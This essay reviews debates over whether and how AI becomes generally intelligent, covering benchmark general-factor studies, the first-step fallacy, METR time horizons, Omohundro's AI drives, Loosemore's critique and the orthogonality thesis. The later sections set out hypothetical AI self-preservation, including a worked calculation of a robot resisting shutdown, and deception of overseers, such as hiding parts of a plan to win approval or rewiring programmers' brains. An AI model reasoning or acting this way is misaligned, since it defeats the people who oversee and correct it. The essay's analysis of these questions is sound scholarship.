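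The best reply from other forum users was that Turing-completeness is a very weak requirement. Computers have met it for decades, and programmers have combined them with planning methods in many ways without getting anything like a human mind. Some extremely simple machines are Turing-complete too, but they would take a very long time to do anything useful. A good computer differs from them in speed, memory and software, all of which improve gradually.

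Ruthenis answered that ordinary planning programs do not plan well with ideas they have invented, and that this is the hard part. That may be true, but the computer analogy doesn't show that the hard part arrives all at once. Another forum user offered an analogy that needs no threshold. A sum starts at 1, and each number added is a fixed fraction of the one before it. With a fraction of 0.5, the total approaches 2. With 0.9 it approaches 10, with 0.99 it approaches 100, and with 1 it grows without limit. If each improvement in a mind makes the next one easier, a small, smooth change in the mind could likewise produce a sudden change in what it achieves.

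The threshold view is also hard to test, because Ruthenis allowed that a newly general system might be weak and look much like its predecessors, as early humans looked much like other apes. In 2023 Ruthenis thought language models had not crossed the threshold, partly because they had produced no scientific breakthroughs. Language models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, after improving over many successive versions. Either they crossed the threshold without an obvious jump, or a system can do original mathematics without crossing it. Neither possibility fits well with the idea that everything important changes at one point, though no model has yet met Ruthenis's stricter test of inventing a new field of science.

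### Whether AI test scores share one factor

If AI systems have something like a general ability, models that do well on one test should usually do well on others. Researchers have checked this by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. They look for the single factor, or weighted combination of scores, that accounts for the most variation between models. That factor would account for about 20 percent of the variation if five tests were unrelated, and 100 percent if all five measured exactly the same thing.

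Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one main factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 percent. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a larger sample and found 75 percent. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also found a main factor in creative work, which accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation across six domains and 76.8 percent after an adjustment for reasoning ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of tests and gives a lower figure of about half.

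Two older studies disagreed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found several factors in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in 2024.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | HELM, a set of language tests | 33% of the variation the tests share |
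| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | not given | drawn from 39 | about 50% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench*, 2026 | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

Most of these studies point to one large factor, but that factor need not be one ability. It could instead reflect the passage of time. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2023 at nearly everything, so test scores that span those years will look closely related. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, where the typical correlation is 0.68 between tests from different categories and 0.79 between tests from the same category. When Krakauer removed the general upward trend, the main factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

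In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) report the largest study, which compared six possible structures of ability using the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six tests. A single general factor was not enough to explain the scores, and six unrelated abilities, one for each test, could not explain why scores on different tests rise together. The researchers preferred a structure with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor specific to each test. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but some kinds of training pushed specific abilities in opposite directions. For example, models trained to follow instructions did better on the test of instruction-following but worse than expected on the test of informal reasoning. Many of the 4,000 models are variants of the same few originals, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

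Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

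Epoch AI found a small sign of the second in a weaker factor that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else. Epoch AI rightly treats this as weak evidence, because the factor was only borderline significant.

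Krakauer reads the recent data as a move towards specialisation. In a four-test comparison, the main factor's share was 92 percent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent for those released after September 2024. But the first group had eight models and the second had four, which is too few to establish a decline. Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations between the five tests are mostly negative and average −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, not of a trade-off between abilities. When a factor weights five tests almost equally, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

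All these studies are also limited because they include only language models, which companies build to be general, from similar designs and text. If the samples had included the chess engine Stockfish and the tests had included chess, Stockfish would have come first in chess and last in everything else. Yudkowsky's remark about pigeons applies here too, because differences among language models can't show what makes language models as a group broader than chess engines.

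A shared factor also doesn't mean that the models think as people do. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and eleven people a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. People mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked. Several models did badly even with a full record of their moves, particularly when they had to read the boxes from a picture. Across the study's tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with the same things as people. These results fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence quite well.

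Researchers can still use the general factor to build a scale, as Epoch AI does by combining 41 tests into one index. The index is useful for comparing models released years apart, since old tests become too easy for newer models. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of each step on such an index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind it. A ten-point increase may not mean the same gain in ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

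### Szabo's prediction and the market

Szabo predicted that specialised machines would easily beat general ones in the market. For software that works with language, the opposite has happened. Epoch AI says that early language models, trained on fairly unselected web text, overtook the specialised programs that had led the field. It says that models at least intended to do everything now dominate the market, with some prominent exceptions for programming.

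Szabo went wrong partly because he thought text such as Wikipedia would be almost meaningless to a computer. In fact, a program could learn a great many skills from text, without the accurate simulations he thought it would need. One model could then serve customers whose work mixes several tasks. A lawyer who wants to summarise a contract, translate a clause and draft a reply would otherwise need three programs and a way to pass work between them.

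Specialised systems still outperform general ones where a task is valuable, well defined and far removed from ordinary text. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. In February it had announced that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier specialised program, at the hardest cases of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Chatbots have not replaced Stockfish at chess either. The two kinds of system do not always compete, because a general model can use specialised programs as tools.

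Investors are still putting more money into general models than specialised ones. Isomorphic has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors, less than a tenth of what Nvidia alone put into OpenAI. Investors may be wrong about what general models will earn, but they are not investing as if specialised machines had easily won.

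## Whether narrow programs are steps towards general ones

Szabo expected engineers to keep building narrow machines that never added up to a general one. Many people have assumed the opposite, that each new thing a computer can do brings general intelligence a little closer. The broad charge against early AI-risk writers is largely that they shared this assumption, and so took a champion chess program or a clever computer worm as a sign that machines were well on the way to human thought.

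### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for decades, called the assumption that narrow programs are steps towards general ones the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that researchers claim they "have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" since their first programs, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

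The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon works because the monkey does get a few metres closer. Its height increases steadily as it climbs, but the tree has a top, and skill at climbing doesn't help with building a rocket. Chess programs' ratings similarly rose for decades without showing how far away general intelligence was.

Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that researchers kept running into. In the 1980s, for example, programmers built "expert systems" by asking specialists for the rules they followed and putting those rules into software. The systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had left out the everyday knowledge they used without noticing.

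Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general AI lie on a continuum. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises this belief as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in all of them. Mitchell's examples include descriptions of Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution" and of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence", as well as IBM's description of its quiz program Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems".

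She can draw on many failed predictions. In 1958 the US Navy expected a simple neural network called the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious. Two years later the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. These failures show that people have often misjudged the distance to general intelligence, but they don't rule out a continuum between narrow programs and general ones. Simon's prediction would also have failed if the continuum existed but was much longer than he supposed.

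### Bundy's four machines

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, blamed the public as much as the researchers. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, complained that "many humans tend to ascribe too much intelligence to narrowly focused AI systems". He gave four examples:

- Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not even move the pieces on a physical board.
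- Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a US government race through mock city streets in 2007. It could do nothing except drive.
- Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not play chess or drive. IBM was adapting it for healthcare and other fields, but Bundy expected each version to be just as narrow.
- AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in March 2016, and could play only Go.

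People who see a machine win at Go tend to assume it must be fairly clever in other ways, since a human champion would be. Bundy thought this assumption was the real danger, and that the threat from AI came from machines that were too dumb. A doctor, for example, might trust a diagnostic program on a disease it wasn't built to diagnose. In the 1980s Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued against a proposed American missile defence that would have had to fire before a human could approve it. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack.

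Bundy also thought that intelligence had many dimensions and that AI was advancing in many directions at once. He rejected the idea of a single scale on which each animal species has its own point and AI gradually moves up. On this view, a chess program can improve without anyone being able to say that it is closer to human intelligence.

### The inference and the step that fails

The reasoning that Dreyfus, Mitchell and Bundy attack goes roughly like this:

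1. A computer can now do something that people need intelligence to do.
2. Every such success moves AI along a single path that leads to general intelligence.
3. The successes keep coming and are getting more impressive.
4. Therefore AI will reach general intelligence if it carries on like this, and probably before long.

The argument fails at the claim about a single path. Deep Blue won by searching, without most of the abilities that people need for chess. Its victory therefore showed only that it had what a computer needs to win at chess, which turned out to be much less than a person needs.

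The words "before long" would fail even if the path existed, since nobody knew its length.

But critics can also reason badly if they accept, correctly, that chess engines and worms are not on the way to general intelligence, and then conclude that general intelligence must be far off. This follows only if nothing else in AI is on the way either. Deutsch, who thinks an AGI differs in kind from every other program, avoided this mistake by allowing that a single missing idea might be enough.

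### Whom the charge fits

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known defender of gradual broadening. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he pointed to the many narrow programs already used in hospitals, banks and aircraft, and expected such programs to take on increasingly broad tasks. He predicted human-level AI for 2029. His expectation that narrow programs would broaden is close to the second step of the argument, but he did not rely on it alone. He also expected scientists to learn how the brain works and copy its methods.

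Bundy objected that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on the growth of computing speed and memory, when progress also needs new algorithms and new concepts. But he agreed with Kurzweil that AI's abilities would broaden. He expected the areas where AI succeeds to "get gradually wider and the areas of dumbness narrower, but not disappear". He doubted that this widening would ever produce a general-purpose machine. Instead, he predicted a "zoo" of diverse systems, each suited to its own task, with people directing them and taking over when a system reached its limits.

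In 2017, Bundy had the stronger argument. Computers could do a growing range of things, but mostly because there were more programs. No chess engine had developed into a program that could do other things. One can connect many narrow programs to a switch that sends each task to the right one, but Bundy noted that researchers generally thought this inadequate, because people combine different abilities to solve a single problem.

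The charge fits Bostrom much less well. He makes the critics' own point in *Superintelligence*, the most influential book on the other side. He calls computer chess "a lesser triumph than many imagined it would be", and explains that people had once supposed a program would need a high degree of general intelligence to play like a grandmaster. His chapter with Yudkowsky also distinguishes Deep Blue from general intelligence. Mitchell does criticise Bostrom, but for a different fallacy, that of treating intelligence as separable from goals, emotions and a body. She doesn't accuse him of believing that narrow programs lead to general ones.

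Bostrom goes on to speculate that general reasoning, like chess, might have a surprisingly simple algorithm. The simplicity of one ability is weak evidence about another, so this would be a poor inference if he relied on it, but he offers it only as a tempting speculation.

The charge fits Good better. In a 1976 remark, he treated success at grandmaster chess as nearly the last step towards general intelligence. It also fits Eshelman and Derrick, who went from Stuxnet to machines more sophisticated than their developers without explaining how one would lead to the other. Otherwise the clearest examples come from companies and the press. A company that calls its quiz program a first step into a new era is advertising, which is poor evidence of what people worried about AI believed.

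### From predicting text to many tasks

Language models are the hardest case for the critics, because their developers begin by training them on one task. The model sees a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model so that the piece that really came next would have had a higher probability. A common way to score this is:

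penalty = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The penalty is 1 bit if p is one half and 3 bits if p is one eighth. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous quantity of text.

Predicting text is a broader task than it sounds, because the text is about almost everything. Knowing how to multiply helps a model predict the end of "17 times 3 is". Guessing the next line of a French translation takes some French, and guessing the next line of a computer program takes some grasp of what the program does. A model that gets better at predicting text therefore has to pick up a little of whatever the writers knew, whereas a chess engine that gets better at its task only learns more chess.

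In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that the leading models of the day were already general, because they could discuss a huge range of topics, do many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn from instructions and examples in the user's request. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and awkward, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and much better machines followed on the same principle. The models the essay described were weak by present standards.

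GPT-3 was an unlucky example for Mitchell to choose. Users could show it a few examples of a task it hadn't been specifically trained for, and it would often do the next one correctly. Developers built the broader models that followed by enlarging and refining the same design, so "step toward general intelligence" seems a fair description of GPT-3. GPT-5 later earned nearly full marks for general knowledge, including everyday physics, on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which suggests that the obstacle Dreyfus identified has been partly overcome.

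A defender of Dreyfus can reply that no narrow program broadened here. Text prediction is one task in form only, and a system trained on nearly every subject was broad from the start. This is a good reply, and it suggests that a more useful way to judge any program is to ask whether improving at its task requires abilities that are useful elsewhere. Predicting human writing passes this test easily, computer chess fails it, and spreading copies of itself through a flaw in Windows fails it completely. But a defender who makes this reply concedes that success at a single, well-defined training task can lead to breadth if the task is the right one.

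After training models on prediction, developers also trained them to follow instructions, use software and solve problems with answers a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to training on checkable problems, which is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Some of the models' breadth therefore comes from people working on one area after another. Kriuk argues that scale alone cannot close the gap between narrow and general intelligence, and proposes an intermediate stage of adaptive systems that is "the road itself". The history of language models partly supports this, since larger models needed a lot of additional training to become as useful as they are.

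### How long a task AI can finish

If language models are on a path to general intelligence, the most widely quoted estimate of how fast they are moving comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

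METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

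- t is the time the task takes a human expert.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

A model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 1 will succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

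| METR's figure published | System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | best public models | about 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

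The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimate the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the figures for individual models, which are rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the original researchers admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

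A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work by itself. Models usually finish tasks much faster than the human experts do. Their success also varies among tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

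The tasks mainly concern software, machine learning and computer security, which is the most important limit on what they show about generality. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer, and it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Even if the software trend reached a year-long horizon, that would not show that general intelligence had arrived. Still, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels, whereas fifty years of progress in chess engines brought no such growth outside chess.

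The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and no colleagues, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. On the simple curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon should finish about 90 percent of three-hour tasks. A 46 percent success rate suggests a horizon of under three hours on the researchers' tasks. The agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, handling 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

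Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this complaint. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models finish 80 percent of the time. Those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and Naam says the gap is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

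Models are weakest at work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

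These results are a serious objection to reading 27 hours as the length of job an employer can hand to a model, but a weaker objection to the idea that models' abilities are becoming broader. A model that finishes nearly half of a research laboratory's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided is some way past the first step towards general intelligence.

### The route and the distance

The critics were right that improving narrow programs was not the route to general ones. Nobody made language models by improving Deep Blue or Stuxnet. But some methods carried over. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever choices lead to success, and developers now use the same method to train language models on mathematics and code. The monkey comparison is therefore a little too harsh on narrow programs. Researchers who build one may learn something that helps them build a general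 system later, even if they can't turn the program itself into one.

Critics did much worse when they inferred that general systems were remote. Bundy called superhuman intelligence a "very remote threat" and wrote that he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect AGI soon. For the foreseeable future, he expected automation to come from coalitions of programs that each did one narrow thing. Within six years, single models were translating, programming and answering medical questions. Bundy defined AGI as a machine that can do every intellectual task a person can, and he can still say that none exists, but his argument from past hype was no guide to how much would change.

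Mitchell was more careful, writing in 2021 that the path to human-level AI was unclear and that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough or something fundamental was missing. She listed several optimistic predictions, including Shane Legg's from 2008 that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". Whether that has happened depends on the definition, as the argument over Astra showed, but Legg's prediction looks much closer to correct than the forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers she cites from 2016 and 2018. The median respondents in those surveys gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060.

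Bart Selman co-chaired the 2009 Asilomar panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he recalls the general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings of danger came from outside the field, and the panel found them alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed some other component would tell the system what was in front of it, but no component could do that. He said that even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race, drove "blind". Once programs could see and hear, all those older methods became more useful together.

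This is better reasoning than the first-step fallacy, which assumes that a machine that has done something clever must be on its way to general intelligence. Selman argued that one missing ability had been holding back many others, which is a reason to expect broader progress. He was also clear about what he didn't know, and common sense was on his list. His example was a sentence about a large ball that goes straight through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out that "it" means the table. Current language models can do that easily.

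Selman also noted that hardly anyone had predicted the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had abandoned them. To succeed, they needed data and several orders of magnitude more computing power. Some safety writers were wrong about this too, including Yudkowsky and colleagues, who had written in 2010 that progress would depend more on new insight than on faster hardware. Kurzweil, whom Bundy criticised for relying on speed and memory, was closer to the truth about hardware, although the programs that benefited most from it were not the narrow ones he had watched spreading through the economy.

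## Whether a generally intelligent machine could pursue a goal literally

A critic can accept that the early writers never mistook a chess engine for a mind and still accuse them of confusion, because in their best-known scenarios a machine has at least a person's general intelligence but pursues its goal as rigidly as a chess engine does. The usual example is a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Deutsch thinks this combination is impossible. Richard Loosemore, and later Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, tried to show exactly where the reasoning behind these scenarios fails.

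### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) considers a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In a conference talk, which Self-Aware Systems published as *AGI-08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he said that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful". Omohundro argued that unless its makers designed it very carefully, the robot would stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do these things.

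*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's own website, explains why a chess robot would resist being unplugged. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a number. Here the number is how many games the robot wins against good players, and it chooses whatever action gives the highest number on average. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games, and someone is about to unplug it. If it does nothing, it will win none. If resisting would take up the time it needs for 100 wins and has a 30 percent chance of success, it can expect 0.3 × 900 = 270 wins, so it resists. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers, because it would then win no chess games.

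The result changes if the designers add to the goal a 1,000-point penalty for disobeying an order to shut down. Resisting then scores 270 − 1,000 = −730, so the robot lets the person unplug it. But it could still avoid the penalty by making sure nobody could give the order, so the designers would have to think of that too.

No chess program could reason like this. To do so, the robot would need several things that chess programs lack:

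- a model of the world beyond the board, which includes the robot itself as a machine with a power supply
- enough understanding of people to predict that one of them is about to pull the plug
- a goal that covers future games, since an engine compares only positions it can reach from the current one
- the ability to make plans out of actions other than chess moves
- practical skills, such as breaking into computers, or the ability to learn them

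Stockfish does nothing to stop a user from closing it mid-game, because its search contains only chess positions. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its programmers gave it, which is true of every existing chess engine.

Omohundro claimed that a harmless goal doesn't make a capable machine harmless. He was writing about sufficiently advanced systems built without special precautions. The harmlessness of chess engines doesn't refute him, because he did not claim that they were dangerous or would gradually become so.

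Still, the chess robot example is misleading, because the name makes the machine sound like a familiar device when nearly everything dangerous about it comes from abilities Omohundro added. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) shortened the argument to advice for a chess player: if you can't play when turned off, you "should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He added that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very smart people went on arguing. The logic is as simple as he thought, but it starts with a machine that can already think about its own off switch.

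### Loosemore's nanny

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacked several scenarios in which an intelligent machine pursues a goal literally. The title refers to a remark by Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip, dopamine being a brain chemical linked to reward. MIRI had described a similar machine that rewired people to be happiest sitting in jars. Yudkowsky had imagined one that learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that Yudkowsky's scenario required a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

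Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into an argument:

1. A machine able to outwit humanity would know its own limits. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its information may be wrong and that it has to stop thinking before it has considered everything.
2. It would therefore know that its reasoning sometimes leads to absurd conclusions.
3. Its programmers would tell it that the dopamine drip was one of these.
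4. The scenario requires the machine to carry on anyway, as if its conclusions could not be wrong.
5. No coherent mind could know that it makes mistakes and also act as if it never did.

Loosemore called the assumption in the fourth step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicted that a machine built with this contradiction would notice it and redesign itself to be safe.

Loosemore also thought the scenarios depended on one kind of design, in which each symbol stands for a definite thing and explicit rules turn goals into plans. He preferred systems in which many simple parts adjust to each other until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Such a system should take more account of context, and no single badly worded goal could ruin it. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the first kind, while about seven billion people were already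 examples of the second.

Language models are much closer to the design Loosemore preferred. Their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that mean little individually, and they usually interpret vague requests sensibly. His view is therefore easier to test now than in 2014, although developers still train these models with explicit measures of success.

One proposed safeguard is to have the machine check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky thought this was a good idea, but warned that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore replies that the machine would have to ask them first. He accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other instruction, and says a designer could easily rank it near the bottom.

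Loosemore is right that a designer can rank asking the programmers' permission above efficiency, but the designer also has to specify what counts as asking. A machine could describe its plan in a way that hid the objectionable part, then truthfully report that the programmers had agreed. People would call that cheating, and a very intelligent machine would presumably know this, but the knowledge would not necessarily stop it.

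### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, from a LessWrong discussion, is the most direct reply to Loosemore. According to this reply, Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests, understand them and realise that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but to carry on because nobody programmed it to want what they wanted. In this debate, saying that a machine cares about something means only that the thing affects what the machine chooses to do.

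If the reply is right, the machine doesn't need to think it is infallible. Suppose its goal is to raise the level of dopamine in human brains. If a doctor warned that a dopamine drip would stop working after a month, a sensible machine would change its plan, because the warning bears on its goal. If the programmers said they had meant something else by happiness, the machine would learn what they intended but nothing new about dopamine, so their objection wouldn't bear on its goal. In the same way, a tax adviser can know exactly what lawmakers intended and still use a loophole they left open, because the adviser works for someone else.

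Krakovna gives humans as a biological example, since they understand the "goals" of the evolutionary process that made them but don't adopt those goals. Evolution favoured a taste for sugar when sweet food was scarce and useful, and people now eat sugar in quantities that harm them. Biologists know that natural selection favours traits that help organisms reproduce, but they still use contraception.

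The example shows that a mind can understand the process that shaped it without pursuing what that process selected for. It is weaker evidence of how often this will happen with machines. Evolution could not instruct people or correct them halfway through their lives, while developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again. But developers can reward only the behaviour they can measure, which may differ from the behaviour they want, as sweetness differs from nourishment.

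This reply also changes the scenario. The machine now understands its instructions, so the danger comes from its makers' failure to give it the goal they intended. Loosemore's argument works against a machine that is supposed to be brilliant yet unable to understand plain English, but not against one that understands perfectly and pursues a different goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

A generally intelligent machine could pursue a goal literally if the orthogonality thesis is true. The thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The chess robot's final goal is to win games, and staying switched on is an instrumental goal.

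*Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the thesis by starting from minds that can calculate how to bring about some outcome. A good engineer could design an efficient paperclip factory without caring about paperclips, and the design would be just as good if the engineer loved them, so skill at making paperclips seems independent of wanting them. The page also notes that the thesis doesn't make all goals equally easy to instil, since any training method will favour some over others.

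*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, allows that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible but argues that some are unlikely to last. Among machines that compete and improve themselves, according to the essay, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open should outlast those that value paperclips. This is plausible if competition is intense, but a machine without rivals would face much less selection pressure. The argument also offers little reassurance, since it implies that the winning goal would probably be neither paperclips nor human morality.

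### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of one kind of intelligence, but object to how writers on AI risk use the thesis. They set out the standard argument as two premises and a conclusion, and claim that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through.

| Part of the argument | Claim | Kind of intelligence |
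|---|---|---|
| Singularity claim | Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it | General: like human intelligence, but much more of it |
| Orthogonality thesis | Any level of intelligence can go with any goals | Instrumental: skill in finding means to a given goal |
| Conclusion | Superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence | Both at once |

An argument fails when a word changes meaning like this. For example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers cannot be dark. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers nearly every field, for the singularity claim. They quote his description of intelligence as a capacity for instrumental reasoning, which fits well with Legg and Hutter's definition, for the orthogonality thesis.

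They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the singularity claim stands but the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People with general intelligence sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A machine that far surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same.

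If the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both about instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis holds but the singularity claim is doubtful. AlphaGo was already superhuman at finding means to its goal, and it threatened nobody because it had no information about anything except Go. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous only by considering things outside the game, such as electricity, opponents and its own survival. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up one battle to win the war. They think a machine able to take over the world would have to be like the general, and they see no reason why such a machine would be unable to question its goal.

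Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary machine called "AlphaGo+++". Writers on AI risk suppose this machine could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They don't suppose it would ever think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call the distinction between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

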